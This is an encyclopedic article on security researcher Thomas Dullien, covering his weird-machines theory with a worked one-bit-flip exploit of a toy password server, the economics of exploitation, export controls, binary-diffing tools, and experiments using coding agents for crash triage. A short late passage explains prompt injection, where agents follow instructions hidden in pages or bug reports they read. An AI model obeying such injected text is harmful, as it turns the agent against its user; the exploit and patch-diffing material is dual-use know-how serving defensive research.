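# Thomas Dullien (Halvar Flake) on language models, vulnerability research and the economics of exploitation

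## Who is Thomas Dullien, and what does he say an exploit is?

Thomas Dullien, also known as Halvar Flake, is a German mathematician and computer security researcher. He specialises in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its compiled form, without the source code. He has developed a theory of what attackers do when they break software. More recently he has written about how far large language models help in finding and diagnosing security flaws, and about why he rejects predictions that an AI will suddenly wipe out humanity.

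### Career

Dullien began reverse engineering as a teenager, according to the programme for his 2024 keynote *Revisiting 2017*. He told the podcast InTechnology that he published this work under a pseudonym because it was legally risky, and that by the time he stopped hiding his real name, nobody recognised it. In 2004 he founded the company that became zynamics, which sold tools for analysing compiled programs. His research on measuring how similar such programs are, the basis of his comparison tool BinDiff, won the Horst Görtz Prize in 2006, according to Ringzer0's *Advisory Board* biography.

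Google bought zynamics in March 2011. At Google, Dullien and his colleague Mark Seaborn turned Rowhammer, a reliability fault in memory chips, into a working attack. After a sabbatical, he joined Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software. Some biographies call him its former head, but this appears to be wrong. His career profile, *Thomas Dullien*, describes a "purely technical position" from 2016 to 2018, and the host of his 2018 talk *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* described him as a security researcher.

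He left Google at the end of 2018 and co-founded optimyze, whose product measured where a company's computers spend their processor time. He told InTechnology that he made the change partly because security work always sets you against somebody, whereas everybody is happy when software runs faster. The software company Elastic completed its purchase of optimyze in November 2021, and Dullien announced his departure in *The end of my Elastic/optimyze journey* (2024). Since 2025 he has worked as a freelance consultant on security and performance. He also co-authored RAPTOR with Gadi Evron, Daniel Cuthbert and colleagues. RAPTOR is an open-source security tool that runs on a coding agent.

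### Some terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that could let someone break a security property, such as the rule that nobody can read a message without its password. An exploit is an input or sequence of actions that uses a vulnerability to make a system do something its designer ruled out. Fuzzing is a way of finding bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

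A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve tasks. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and act on the results.

### Weird machines

The definition of an exploit above is informal. In the abstract of his 2018 talk, Dullien blamed the lack of a clear definition for poor teaching and muddled thinking about defences. Practitioners already used the phrase "weird machine" loosely for the accidental computer that a bug opens up to an attacker. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, a short history of the idea, lists a 2011 talk by Dullien among the early elaborations and calls his 2017 paper the most notable recent step towards a formal account.

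That paper, Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), begins with the software the programmer wanted to write. A finite-state machine is a set of possible states and rules for which input moves the machine from one state to another. Real computers have finite memory, so a finite-state machine can describe any real program, even if the machine is enormous and nobody writes it down. Dullien calls the version the programmer has in mind the intended finite-state machine. He needs it because a "flaw" only makes sense by comparison with what a bug-free program would have done.

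The programmer cannot buy a processor that behaves like this one machine and no other. What the programmer has is a general-purpose processor, plus the ability to write a program that makes it emulate the intended machine. The processor has many more states than the machine it emulates, since every combination of values in memory counts as a different state, as does every position in the program. Dullien divides them into three groups:

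- Sane states represent a state of the intended machine. Many different arrangements of memory can represent the same one.
- Transitory states occur partway through an intended step, for example when the program has written a password to memory but not yet the secret that goes with it. From here the processor always reaches the intended destination, whatever input arrives next, and it outputs nothing on the way.
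- Weird states are all the others. They have no counterpart in the intended machine.

Programming mistakes are the most common cause of weird states, but errors in storing or transmitting the program can also cause them. Hardware faults can too, as in Rowhammer, where repeatedly reading one row of memory changes bits in adjacent rows.

When the processor enters a weird state, it keeps applying the code's usual steps to memory contents that those steps were never meant to handle. Each new input from the attacker triggers another step and changes memory again. The inputs have in effect become instructions, and the computer that executes them is the weird machine.

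Dullien argues that sending input to a program is always a kind of programming. The developer thinks of the code and the contents of memory as the program, and of the input as data. An attacker can treat the input as the program and the contents of memory as the data, and the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. This hardly matters while the system stays in sane states, because input can only move it between states the designer allowed for. In a weird state the attacker has far more freedom, but the machine is very hard to program. Nobody designed its instruction set, so the attacker has to discover what each instruction does and cannot tell in advance how many states are reachable.

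On Dullien's account, an attacker chooses a suitable sane state to start from, enters a weird state, and then runs a program, the exploit, on the weird machine until it violates a security property. Dullien prefers this to the popular approach of showing that a bug gives the attacker a Turing-complete machine, which could in principle compute anything. An attacker who wants a stored password only needs to get the password, not to compute anything.

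### The password server

The paper's example is a tiny server that stores secrets under passwords. A user sends a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If the password is new, the server stores the pair. If the server already holds that password, it outputs the matching secret and deletes the stored pair. It can hold 5,000 pairs.

Informally, the security property is that nobody can get a secret without knowing or guessing its password. Dullien makes this precise with a game like those used in cryptography. The attacker prepares a strategy for interacting with the server (formally, a probability distribution over machines that read the server's outputs and determine the next inputs). The defender then picks a password and a secret at random. The attacker's machine exchanges any number of messages with the server, the defender stores the pair, and the machine continues for any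 number of further messages. If it sends *m* messages in total, the chance that the server ever outputs the defender's secret must be no more than *m*/2³², which is what blind guessing would achieve.

Dullien then lets the attacker pause the program once, at any point after the defender has stored the pair, flip one bit of memory and let the program resume. The attacker can choose any bit outside the first seven memory cells, which represent the processor's registers, but cannot change the program's code, which the model keeps separate from the data. Few real attackers can be this precise. Dullien deliberately assumes a very strong attacker because a program that withstands one will also withstand weaker ones.

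He writes the server in two ways. The flat-array version keeps passwords and secrets side by side in a fixed block of memory and searches from the beginning each time. The linked-list version, which is meant to be more efficient, stores each pair with a third number, a pointer, that gives the location of the next entry.

One flipped bit breaks the linked list. The attacker stores three pairs, waits for the defender to store one, then withdraws two pairs and stores two new ones in their place. One of the attacker's entries now points to another, which sits directly before the defender's in memory. In the table of relevant cells, (p3, s3) and (p4, s4) are the attacker's last two pairs, (pd, sd) is the defender's, and n4 and nd are pointers.

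| Cell | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | pointer to 6 | p4 | s4 | n4 | pd | sd | nd |
| After the flip | pointer to 7 | p4 | s4 | n4 | pd | sd | nd |
| After the next message | pointer to 7 | p4 | s4 | n4 | 12 | sd | nd |

The flip changes the pointer from 6 to 7, so the server reads an entry that starts one cell too late. It treats the attacker's secret s4 as a password, n4 as the secret, and the defender's password as a pointer. When the attacker sends s4 as a password, the server finds a match, outputs n4 and marks the three cells as free. To do this, it writes the location of the next free space, 12, into the last cell, replacing the defender's password. The attacker then sends 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret.

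The attack takes nine messages and works essentially every time, although the security property allows a success rate of only about two in a billion for that many messages. The last two messages are the exploit itself, a two-instruction program for an unintended machine.

The flat array resists the same attacker. Dullien proves this by showing that an ordinary attacker, who can only send messages, can reproduce anything the bit flip achieves using at most 10,000 extra messages. Every cell in the array holds a password or a secret, so there are only five cases, in which the flip alters a password, alters a secret, or erases a pair by turning its password into zero. All of these lead to sane states, and an ordinary attacker who knows the password can get the same result by withdrawing the pair and storing a different one. This may require filling up to 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and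 clearing them afterwards, which is why the limit is 10,000. An attacker who doesn't know the password gains nothing from the flip, because the altered password is just as hard to guess.

The other two possible flips do lead to weird states. One leaves two pairs with the same password, and the other leaves a pair whose secret is zero. But these states give an attacker very little to program. Any further message keeps the server in the same kind of weird state or returns it to a sane one, and an ordinary attacker can obtain every output produced along the way.

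The imitation argument caps the bit-flipping attacker's chance of success at (*m* + 10,000)/2³². Dullien states the conclusion a little more strongly, saying that the attacker gains not even a single bit of advantage, which would mean the attack never doubles the odds of a guess. His final inequality does not establish that for attacks of fewer than 10,000 messages. This makes little practical difference, because 10,000 extra guesses add only about one chance in 430,000.

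The difference between the two versions is the pointers. The server still handles a corrupted password as a password, but a corrupted pointer changes how it interprets the neighbouring cells, and the attacker can use that to take the attack further.

### From the toy to real software

The proof covers an attacker who can flip one bit, once, and cannot alter registers or code. It does not cover an attacker who can flip two bits or overwrite a whole cell, and Dullien lists several such attackers as worth studying. It also depends on two lemmas that he leaves the reader to check against the code, which is reasonable for a 45-line listing but would be hopeless for a web browser. Patrick Durusau, in notes on a talk Dullien gave about the paper, recorded that the example is "several orders of magnitude" simpler than most software. The flat array is also slower, because the program has to search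 through its entries one by one. Dullien leaves open which other data structures could offer similar resistance and how much slower they would be.

Another criticism is that the intended machine exists mainly in a programmer's head. In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019) proposed replacing it with the program's source code, read according to the rules of its programming language. An exploit is then any behavior an attacker can cause in the compiled program that no surrounding code could cause in the source program. They object that Dullien's approach counts some C programs as exploits even though they break the language's rules harmlessly. This objection seems to fit his definition of a weird state better than his definition of an exploit, which requires a broken security property.

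Their own definition has a different gap. In one of their examples, an attacker tricks a login function into printing its hard-coded password. This does not count as an exploit under their definition, because other C code could have printed the same text without any trick. Dullien's approach would count it if somebody had listed the password's secrecy among the security properties. His version remains a reference point for formal work. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) gives informal proof sketches and cites his "more formal treatment" as the model for making them more rigorous.

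The main practical consequence is that not every bug is exploitable. A bug may let an attacker put the software into a weird state, but whether any program for the resulting machine breaks a security property depends on the details of the code and its data structures. An attacker also doesn't need to hijack the order in which instructions run, though attacks on memory usually aim to do so. In the linked-list attack, the server executes its own code in the proper order throughout. Dullien therefore doubts defences that block one attack technique, since an attacker can work out a substitute once and reuse it. He prefers defences that detect corrupted memory and shut the program down.

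It also follows that calling a bug harmless is a strong claim, because it means that no such program exists for a machine nobody has ever programmed. Dullien cites flaws in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server that much of the security community wrongly dismissed as impossible to exploit. He told InTechnology that colleagues at Google reacted the same way to Rowhammer. They said a random bit flip wouldn't get an attacker very far, until he and Seaborn thought of filling memory with data in which almost any flip had a decent chance of being useful.

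## Why does he think attack is cheap and defence hard, and does AI change that?

The theory of weird machines explains what an attacker does with a bug, but not why a device with a simple job contains so much machinery that an attacker can misuse. Dullien gave an economic explanation for this in "Security, Moore's law, and the anomaly of cheap complexity", his keynote at CyCon 2018, a NATO conference on cyber conflict.

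### Cheap complexity

For most of history, a more complex device cost more to build than a simpler one, so designers had good reason to leave out whatever a device didn't need. Dullien's first premise is that this no longer holds for computing. Princeton CITP's *The anomaly of cheap complexity*, a summary of the talk, gives his two reasons. First, any computer can simulate any other, so one processor design can replace many special-purpose machines. Second, under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially, making general-purpose processors extremely cheap. A processor from 2018 had a thousand times as many transistors as one from 1989. The ARM Cortex-M0, a very basic processor, costs pennies and is more powerful than some supercomputers of the 20th century.

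A manufacturer that needs a simple machine therefore buys a complex one and writes software to make it behave like the simple one. Cybersecpolitics' *Security, Moore's Law, and Cheap Complexity* (2018), a point-by-point paraphrase of the keynote, adds that exploits unlock the complexity the software had hidden. That complexity includes the weird states described in Dullien's 2017 paper.

An electronic door lock (the example is not Dullien's) shows why the insecure product can be the sensible one to make. The lock needs only a handful of states, and a chip that could do nothing else would give an attacker little to work with. But the lock company would have to recover the cost of designing that chip from sales of locks alone, while the makers of a general-purpose processor spread their design costs over a vast number of devices. A general-purpose chip also runs a free operating system and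 lets the company add features later. A competitor that used the custom chip would have a more expensive product, and most of its customers couldn't tell that it was safer.

Dullien sees the same pattern in software, where a huge general-purpose operating system costs nothing but a small one built for a single purpose would be very expensive. He quoted the novelist Robert Heinlein's point that nobody designing an electric motor would add a bathtub just because one was available, and commented that "Software makes adding bathtubs, bouquets of flowers, and rocks, almost free."

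He also applied the argument to hardware. Some of the transistors on any chip are bad, and chip makers have a strong incentive to sell the least reliable chips they can without customers detecting the faults. Rowhammer showed that such faults matter for security. An average laptop also contains about 40 processors, each running its own firmware (built-in software), which the owner has no real way to inspect. If someone else may have controlled a device, its owner can never be certain of having regained control.

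Dullien accepted that security had improved a lot in the previous 15 years, but said that complexity had grown faster. In his experience, only controlling complexity had ever produced real gains. This is a practitioner's judgement, and transistor counts only weakly support it, because a chip with a thousand times more transistors doesn't necessarily offer a thousand times more ways to break in. In his own password-server example, one flipped bit broke one version but not the other, although both ran on the same processor design. Cheap processors supply the spare states, but the software largely determines whether an attacker can use them.

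Colleagues who saw a draft of the talk told him to end on a more optimistic note. He gave society a 10% chance of getting this right.

### Buyers, vendors and blame

A low price makes an insecure product a rational choice only if the manufacturer avoids most of the cost of a break-in. Dullien had discussed that side of the problem a year earlier in his Black Hat Asia keynote, *Why We are Not Building a Defendable Internet* (2017). He wrote in the abstract that attackers can concentrate on technical problems, whereas most defensive problems are "political and organisational".

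One of these is that customers have little power over suppliers. A few large companies dominate the market, and most businesses have almost no say in how the products they buy are designed. The chief information security officer, who has to defend those products, has even less. According to Computer Weekly's *How IT can be more defensible*, Dullien said a security industry had grown up to sell an approximation of what these customers wanted. Some of its products add risk. He gave the example of antivirus software that opens email attachments using antiquated code with full control of the computer.

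He thinks security officers buy such products to avoid blame. Their biggest risk, he told Dark Reading (2017), is being seen to have missed a threat. A product that looks like a reasonable choice removes that risk whether or not it works. "If you've bought a product, and the product fails", he said, at least the failure isn't your fault.

Software companies praise and promote programmers for new features, but "nobody gets promoted for deleting 800 lines of code" that might have security flaws. Dullien suggested that companies treat software like a balance sheet, on which every installed program brings some daily benefit and some chance of a large loss. As a rule of thumb, he said that 90% of the risk sits in code that provides 10% of the benefit. If that is even roughly right, removing little-used features would reduce risk while giving up little benefit, and companies neglect this defence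 because they don't reward it.

He also hoped that insurers might help by charging less to companies with sound defences and by combining the buying power of many customers to put pressure on suppliers. But he saw that there is little historical data, that technology changes too quickly for old data to be a good guide, and that a bad enough breach could mean replacing every device a company owns. On the technical side, he proposed devices that can list all the code they are able to run, including firmware, and display a fingerprint of it. Manufacturers would publish matching fingerprints in a public ledger, so that an owner could check that a device runs only code its makers have vouched for.

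### The cost of the next exploit

In the slides for his BSides Zurich keynote, *Repeated vs. single-round games in security*, Dullien (2017) argued that because attackers attack repeatedly, what matters is their marginal cost, which is the cost of finding, exploiting or breaking into one more target after having already done so several times. Security professionals often say that a defence is worthwhile if it raises the attacker's costs, but he objected that they usually count the cost of one attack.

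Dullien estimated that a newcomer needs between one and four months to get to know a modern browser's code. After that, finding more bugs is easier, because bugs in browsers aren't scarce. Suppose that learning the code takes four months and each bug then takes two weeks, a figure chosen only for illustration. The first bug takes four and a half months, but ten bugs take nine months, or less than one month each. Someone who hears that an expert took over four months to find a flaw will therefore overestimate the effort per flaw for people who do this for a living.

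Similar bugs in the same program produce similar weird machines, so an attacker who has learned to program one has a head start on writing the next exploit. This weakens defences such as address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places parts of a program at unpredictable locations in memory. Dullien said that attackers have to work out how to defeat ASLR once for each combination of application and type of bug, and don't necessarily have to do it again for every new bug. The program's users and developers have to deal with the added complexity and harder debugging for as long as the defence stays in place.

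Break-ins also get cheaper because companies trust the software and networks of other companies, which in turn trust others. An attacker who controls several of them can often reach another at almost no cost. Dullien's examples included the 2017 compromise of CCleaner, a popular clean-up program for PCs.

Dullien argued that some defences may help the people who sell zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the vendor doesn't yet know about. Defences that make it harder to get started drive away hobbyists first, since few people will spend six months of unpaid work on a pastime. Those hobbyists used to find and report bugs, which left fewer bugs and made them harder to find. With fewer hobbyists, a seller who has already done the initial work can keep finding bugs with little extra work. Locked-down phones have the same effect. A defender needs a working exploit just to examine the phone, has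 to report it, and then needs another, while an attacker can keep one unreliable exploit for years.

Dullien labelled his cost curves as illustrations, so the slides don't establish how large any of these effects are. He also made an exception for programs with low complexity and few remaining bugs, such as the remote-login software OpenSSH, where each additional flaw becomes much harder to find. By contrast, he said that adding defences around code that stays full of bugs had never made such a program secure.

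### Export controls on intrusion software

Dullien had already made a similar complaint about export controls related to "intrusion software". Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who agree to require licences for exports of listed technologies, added these controls in December 2013. They defined intrusion software as software built or altered to escape monitoring tools or defeat a device's "protective countermeasures", and that also either extracts or alters data, or changes a program's "standard execution path" so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

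On his blog, addxorrol (2015), Dullien called the change an egregious mistake. Any demonstration exploit that beats ASLR and runs the attacker's code fits the definition. Researchers need such exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and they have to make them reliable enough to be dangerous. They then face bad choices. Vendors may treat a report as blackmail and respond with legal threats, or take months to fix the flaw, while other buyers offer money and vague assurances about lawful use.

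He expected the controls to make the worst of these choices the safest. He lived in Switzerland, worked with colleagues around the world and sometimes carried working exploits across borders. By his reading, doing this without a licence would be a crime. To show how a government might abuse such a rule, he imagined Bob, a researcher in the fictional country of Elbonia who reports browser flaws to an American company. The local intelligence service wants Bob's exploits to use against violent separatists. Its officers tell him that he has been breaking export law, but that future licences will be easy to get if he gives the service each exploit three months before anyone else.

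Dullien thought the burden would fall on independent researchers, companies with international teams, and the volunteers who pass samples of government spyware between countries to analyse them. He expected governments to gain leverage over researchers at home, and defence contractors to benefit because they already employ people of one nationality and are on good terms with the authorities. He supported the aim of limiting surveillance but wanted the members to repeal the change. As a precedent, he pointed to governments' use of export licences to get weaker encryption or access to keys. But the story of Bob is hypothetical, and Dullien cited no researcher whom a government had pressured in this way.

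Supporters of the controls could point to real cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) described how the Ethiopian government used technology from Gamma International, a company based in Britain and Germany, against a citizen in Maryland. Existing rules didn't cover some of these products. France and Britain had faced particular criticism for allowing such exports, and each proposed an addition to the list.

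Dullien's statement that the members had "added exploits" to the list was too simple, because what the text controlled is disputed. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), who opposed the wording, pointed out that it first defines intrusion software and then lists separate "controlled items". Experts involved in the negotiations told the legal site Just Security that they meant to restrict the systems that deliver and operate intrusion software, not exploits that researchers use legitimately.

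His concern still had a basis in the text. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* accepted the officials' account of their intentions, but warned that the controls also covered "technology" for developing intrusion software, which could include a researcher's technical knowledge. The digital rights group EFF wanted to hold sellers of surveillance tools accountable, but it called the draft American rules vague and overbroad.

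The members later clarified the wording. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) cited Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who had worked on the changes, as saying that cross-border sharing for vulnerability disclosure and incident response no longer needed a licence. This covers Bob's reports to the browser company, but it is less clear that it helps two researchers in different countries who are developing a new exploitation method together, which was another of Dullien's concerns.

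Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally, has a similar worry about AI. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, posted with Erin Ptacek in March 2026, he predicted that attacks on hospitals would lead politicians to regulate AI-driven security research. He thinks such rules would impose "asymmetric costs on defenders", because attackers could turn to unregulated Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A friend of his who works on policy disagreed, citing the failure of SB-1047, a California bill on AI safety.

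### What coding agents make cheaper

Ptacek's worry about regulation follows from his prediction that coding agents would drastically change the economics of exploit development within months. He expected that much of the most important vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, would then consist of pointing an agent at a program's source code and typing "find me zero days".

He argues that a shortage of expert attention has protected most software. Browser specialists used to study how font libraries arrange memory, because font code handles a lot of data that attackers control and browsers are valuable targets. Few experts studied routers, printers or hospital systems as closely. A language model already contains much of this knowledge, along with the documented types of bug. It can also test whether an exploit works, and keep trying as long as somebody pays for the computing time. Nicholas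 Carlini of Anthropic told Ptacek that he runs the same request once for every file in a project, then asks the agent to check each report it produced.

In the terms of Dullien's 2017 talk, which he did not himself apply to agents, agents reduce the work needed to get started. That lets in criminals who could never have spent four months learning a browser's code. It also lets hobbyists and defenders back in, and on Dullien's reasoning their return should make bugs scarcer and the next exploit harder to develop, but only if somebody fixes the bugs.

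Early reports from researchers suggest that agents find many vulnerabilities. Carlini's team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated, high-severity vulnerabilities, according to Ptacek. Some of the people he spoke to were already seeing sharp rises in confirmed reports. Others had run simple agent loops over programs they had studied before and found serious flaws they had missed. These accounts don't show how many of the flaws criminals go on to use. Ptacek predicts that attackers will stop choosing their targets carefully and "just aim at everything".

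It is less clear whether anyone can fix flaws at the same rate. Open-source developers had spent 18 months complaining about many worthless vulnerability reports, and Ptacek agrees that they were right. But he says the newer models find real flaws, so the same developers may soon face a steady supply of verified, serious flaws. He asks whether their projects can keep up, but doesn't answer.

AI saves attackers work in developing exploits as well as in finding bugs. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a post from April 2026, describes agents that start from a crash and improve an exploit step by step until it works. This makes defences useless if they mainly made the attacker's work tedious. Ptacek adds that keeping source code secret now offers little protection, because agents can reason directly from a compiled program.

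Some parts of an attack may remain difficult. One of Ptacek's friends, at a large vendor, expects several layers of defence to keep exploitation difficult even when vulnerabilities are easy to find. Another researcher noted that many techniques have never been written down, and doubted whether agents would rediscover them. Both spoke in March 2026, before Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of a leap in hacking ability, so their doubts may already be out of date. Even with a better exploit, a criminal still has to choose a victim and turn access into money.

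Defenders have more work left to do. Maintainers must check each report and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. The fix then has to reach users. Willis (2025), writing for Google's Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", in which the original developer has a fix ready but the companies that build on the code haven't yet passed the fix to their users. Ptacek points out that some equipment needs a person to drive to it and press a button. The security writer Bruce Schneier adds on his blog, Schneier on Security, that many systems can't receive patches and many others never get the patches that exist.

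Agents probably make these delays more dangerous. In his 2017 slides, Dullien mocked vendors for acting as if a patch didn't reveal the bug it fixes. Comparing the program before and after the patch shows an attacker where to look. He said this is hard the first time and easy after many repetitions. An agent that can read compiled code could make it easy the first time too, so attackers could quickly use a published fix to attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

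Schneier is more hopeful about the long term, when he expects AI to find and fix vulnerabilities as a normal part of writing software. By Dullien's reasoning, whether that would be enough depends on what companies do with cheaper code. Agents could make it cheaper to build the small, purpose-built operating system that he said was too expensive, which would weaken one premise of his 2018 argument. But they also make it cheaper to add features, which the incentives he described in 2017 encourage.

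## What can language models do in vulnerability research, in his experience?

Dullien was describing work he had done himself when he said that a patch reveals the bug it fixes. He had spent years building tools that compare compiled programs, long before language models could help. The best known, BinDiff, uses no machine learning, and a later tool, FunctionSimSearch, uses a simple form of it.

### BinDiff

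A small change to a program's source code can alter much of the compiled file. The compiler may store values in different registers, reorder instructions or swap the two outcomes of a branch, so comparing two versions instruction by instruction produces many false differences. In *Graph-based comparison of Executable Objects*, Dullien and Rolles compared the programs' structure instead. They treated a program as a network of functions linked by their calls to one another. Each function is itself a network of basic blocks, stretches of instructions without branches.

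The method starts with functions that are easy to recognise in both versions, for example because they refer to the same piece of text. It then looks for matches among the functions that call a matched pair and the functions the pair calls. Finding the right match among three or four candidates is much easier than among thousands. To compare candidates, the method counts each function's basic blocks, the links between them and the calls to other functions. It picks the candidate with the closest counts, or none if there is a tie. Each new pair can lead to others. When there are no more functions to match, the method matches basic blocks in a similar way, and then individual instructions.

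The method uses prime numbers to match blocks of code even when their instructions have been reordered. It gives each type of instruction its own odd prime and multiplies the primes together. If "move" is 3, "add" is 5 and "call" is 7, a block with one of each gives 105 in any order, and no other combination does. To save time, the method keeps only the last 64 bits of the product, so different blocks can occasionally give the same result. Dullien and Rolles called this "definitely safe" for sequences of fewer than 14 instructions drawn from 100 types, but for 13 instructions their formula only limits the chance of a false match to about 60%. The real chance is almost certainly tiny, and for seven or fewer instructions it is zero, because the product always fits in 64 bits.

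They tested the method on two variants of the Bagle trojan, one of which an analyst had already studied and annotated. It matched all but six functions in the new variant, and only three functions had changed significantly. It also carried over all but 10 of the 1,524 comments in the matched functions, in less than 30 seconds.

Another test used a Microsoft security update whose details the company wouldn't publish. Only 8 of the 1,655 functions in the file had changed. Some of the changes added a limit on a number an attacker could control. Without the limit, a huge value made a size calculation overflow, so the program reserved too little memory and then wrote past the end of it. Microsoft had put the limit in the program that called the faulty library function, not in the library, which could have left other programs that used the library exposed.

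BinDiff had reduced the search to eight functions, but a person still had to work out what the changes meant. Dullien later tried to get a language model to do a similar diagnosis.

### FunctionSimSearch

Software companies often copy open-source libraries into their products and fail to update the copies. An attacker who recognises an old copy can use a known vulnerability without finding a new one. Dullien built FunctionSimSearch to find such copies in compiled programs, and described it in *Helping researchers find 0ld days* (2018).

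The tool breaks each function down into features, such as short sequences of instructions, small pieces of the branching structure and unusual constants. Each feature has its own fixed pattern of 128 bits. For each of the 128 positions, the tool adds one for every feature with a 1 there and subtracts one for every feature with a 0. That bit of the function's hash, or fingerprint, is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Functions that share most of their features have similar totals, so their hashes differ in only a few bits, which a processor can count almost instantly.

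Some features matter more than others. Nearly every function begins with similar instructions, for example, so those instructions are weak evidence of where the code came from. Dullien therefore used machine learning to give each feature a weight. He compiled the same code with different compilers and settings, which produced about 218,000 pairs of functions that should match and about as many that shouldn't.

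He trained the tool by penalising matching functions when their totals had opposite signs, and non-matching functions when they were too close. He couldn't train it directly on the number of differing bits, because a tiny change to a weight usually flips no bits and so gives no indication of which way to adjust the weight. He also couldn't just make the totals of matching functions as close as possible, because the easiest way to do that was to shrink the weights of their shared features to zero.

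For new variants of functions used in training, non-matching pairs differed on average by just over 10 bits more than matching pairs before training, and by almost 25 bits more afterwards. For entirely new functions, this gap grew only from 11.42 to 12.81 bits.

Searches improved much less. When Dullien accepted matches that differed by up to 10 bits, training cut the share of irrelevant results from about 15% to 5%, but it also cut the share of true matches found from about 45% to 33%. With irrelevant results at 15% for both versions, the untrained one found about 45% of the true matches and the trained one about 40%. Training therefore helped only users who wanted fewer false alarms than the untrained version could achieve.

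The tool found a modified copy of libtiff, an image library, in a Windows component. Dullien was confident in the match because Microsoft's debugging information gave the function the same name as in libtiff. In another search, two functions agreed on 125 of 128 bits but were unrelated; both simply checked a series of values. A genuine match in the same search had the same score, so the score alone couldn't distinguish real matches from false ones.

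Dullien said the tool could reliably find only about 40% of the cases he cared about. He guessed that searching for distinctive text from a library would be the most effective method more than 90% of the time, since compilers generally leave text unchanged. He suggested that academic researchers ask how much their more sophisticated methods added to a plain text search.

### From scepticism to experiments

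Dullien gave a keynote on AI in attack and defence at the ZeroNights conference in Moscow in 2017, and returned to the subject in Austin on 24 February 2024. In his abstract for the Austin talk, he said he would discuss what had changed in seven years and what had stayed the same, but didn't give his conclusions.

In July 2024, Dullien wrote that he had always been sceptical of using machine learning in "adversarial (security) scenarios", although he liked that the field had become important. In such scenarios, somebody is trying to defeat the system. Spammers, for instance, change their messages to get past a filter that has learned from old spam. FunctionSimSearch mostly avoided this problem, because compilers' changes to code aren't meant to hide anything.

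That post began a series of experiments on small neural networks. Dullien used networks whose units pass positive numbers on unchanged and shrink negative ones. Such a network divides its inputs into flat-sided regions and applies a different simple formula in each. He plotted how the boundaries between these regions shifted during training. In the fifth post, from July 2025, he compared coding assistants. By then he thought language models could solve many problems that no earlier algorithm could, and he expected them to keep improving.

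### Receipts for crash triage

Later that year, Dullien tried to teach Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do crash triage, which means working out why a program crashed and whether the cause is a security flaw. He described this small experiment in *Ask your LLM for receipts* (December 2025). It didn't really test his old objection to machine learning, because nobody was trying to fool the model.

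Crash triage is difficult because a program often crashes far from the mistake. One function might free a block of memory while another still holds a pointer to it. The program runs normally until it uses that pointer, perhaps millions of instructions later, and the line where it crashes may be correct.

Dullien took a few crashes from the bug tracker of ffmpeg, a widely used program for processing audio and video. Claude Code's first reports on them were well written and looked like competent diagnoses, but the causes they gave were wrong. A language model can easily make this mistake because the source code and the crash location usually fit several plausible explanations.

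He then redesigned the process so that the agent could find out what had happened when the program ran. It had four sources of evidence:

- Execution traces show which functions ran, and in what order.
- Coverage data shows which lines of code ran at all. An explanation that depends on a line that never ran must be wrong.
- A memory-error detector stops the program at the first invalid use of memory it notices, which is often earlier than the crash. It can also report where the program reserved and freed the memory.
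- A replayable recording lets the agent run the same crash again, stop at any point and inspect the values in memory.

One agent has to explain the crash step by step and support each step with evidence, which Dullien calls receipts. A second agent checks the explanation and rejects any step without evidence. A person can then replay the recording to see whether the events happened as described.

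Suppose the agent concludes that a video file with a false frame size caused ffmpeg to reserve too little memory. No simple test can show whether that whole explanation is true. But it depends on smaller claims that the agent can check, such as that the program read a particular number from the file, that it reserved 64 bytes, and that a later instruction wrote to the 65th. If the recording shows that the program reserved 4,096 bytes, the explanation fails, however convincing it sounds. (These figures are only an illustration, not from one of Dullien's cases.)

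Checking the steps in an explanation doesn't catch every error. The events may all have happened without causing the crash, and the second agent is also a language model that can misread the evidence. A recording also covers only one run. It can show that a particular input corrupted memory, but not that an attacker couldn't do something worse with a different input, so it is much more useful for explaining a bug than for showing that the bug isn't exploitable.

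Dullien gives no success rate, and a few crashes from one program wouldn't be enough to estimate one. His experiment shows how convincing false reports can be and provides a sensible way to catch some of them. It doesn't show how often the redesigned process gets the right answer, or which of the four tools helps most.

A test by Undo, a company that sells recording software, supports the use of recordings. *We Let AI Debug a GDB Crash* describes a crash in the debugger GDB, caused by the use of memory that the program had already freed. The code at the crash site looked fine. Without a recording, the agents failed every time, even though they could add logging, recompile the program and run it again. Undo says that the models, code and commands were the same with and without the recording, and that only the recording made the difference. The company has an interest in this result and tested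 only one bug, but it was the kind of bug for which the crash site gives little help.

Dullien contributed his crash-analysis agents to RAPTOR, which gives a general coding agent instructions and tools for security work. Other researchers can therefore use his procedure on their own crashes.

### When the agent is the risk

An agent that can run commands can also harm the person using it. Dullien described an agent as a random text generator connected to a command line, so anything could happen. Later, in March 2026, he published *Slightly safer vibecoding by adopting old hacker habits* in response to worries about supply-chain attacks and prompt injection. "Vibecoding" means letting an AI write software with little or no review of the code. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker hides malicious code in a package that other programs use. In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions contained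 in text it reads.

Prompt injection fits Dullien's argument that sending input to a program is a kind of programming, because whoever wrote a web page can program the agent that reads it. The attacker doesn't need to corrupt any memory, because a language model receives its instructions and its data both as text. Prompt injection is also a risk in crash triage, since the files and bug reports an agent examines may come from an attacker.

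### Big Sleep and AIxCC

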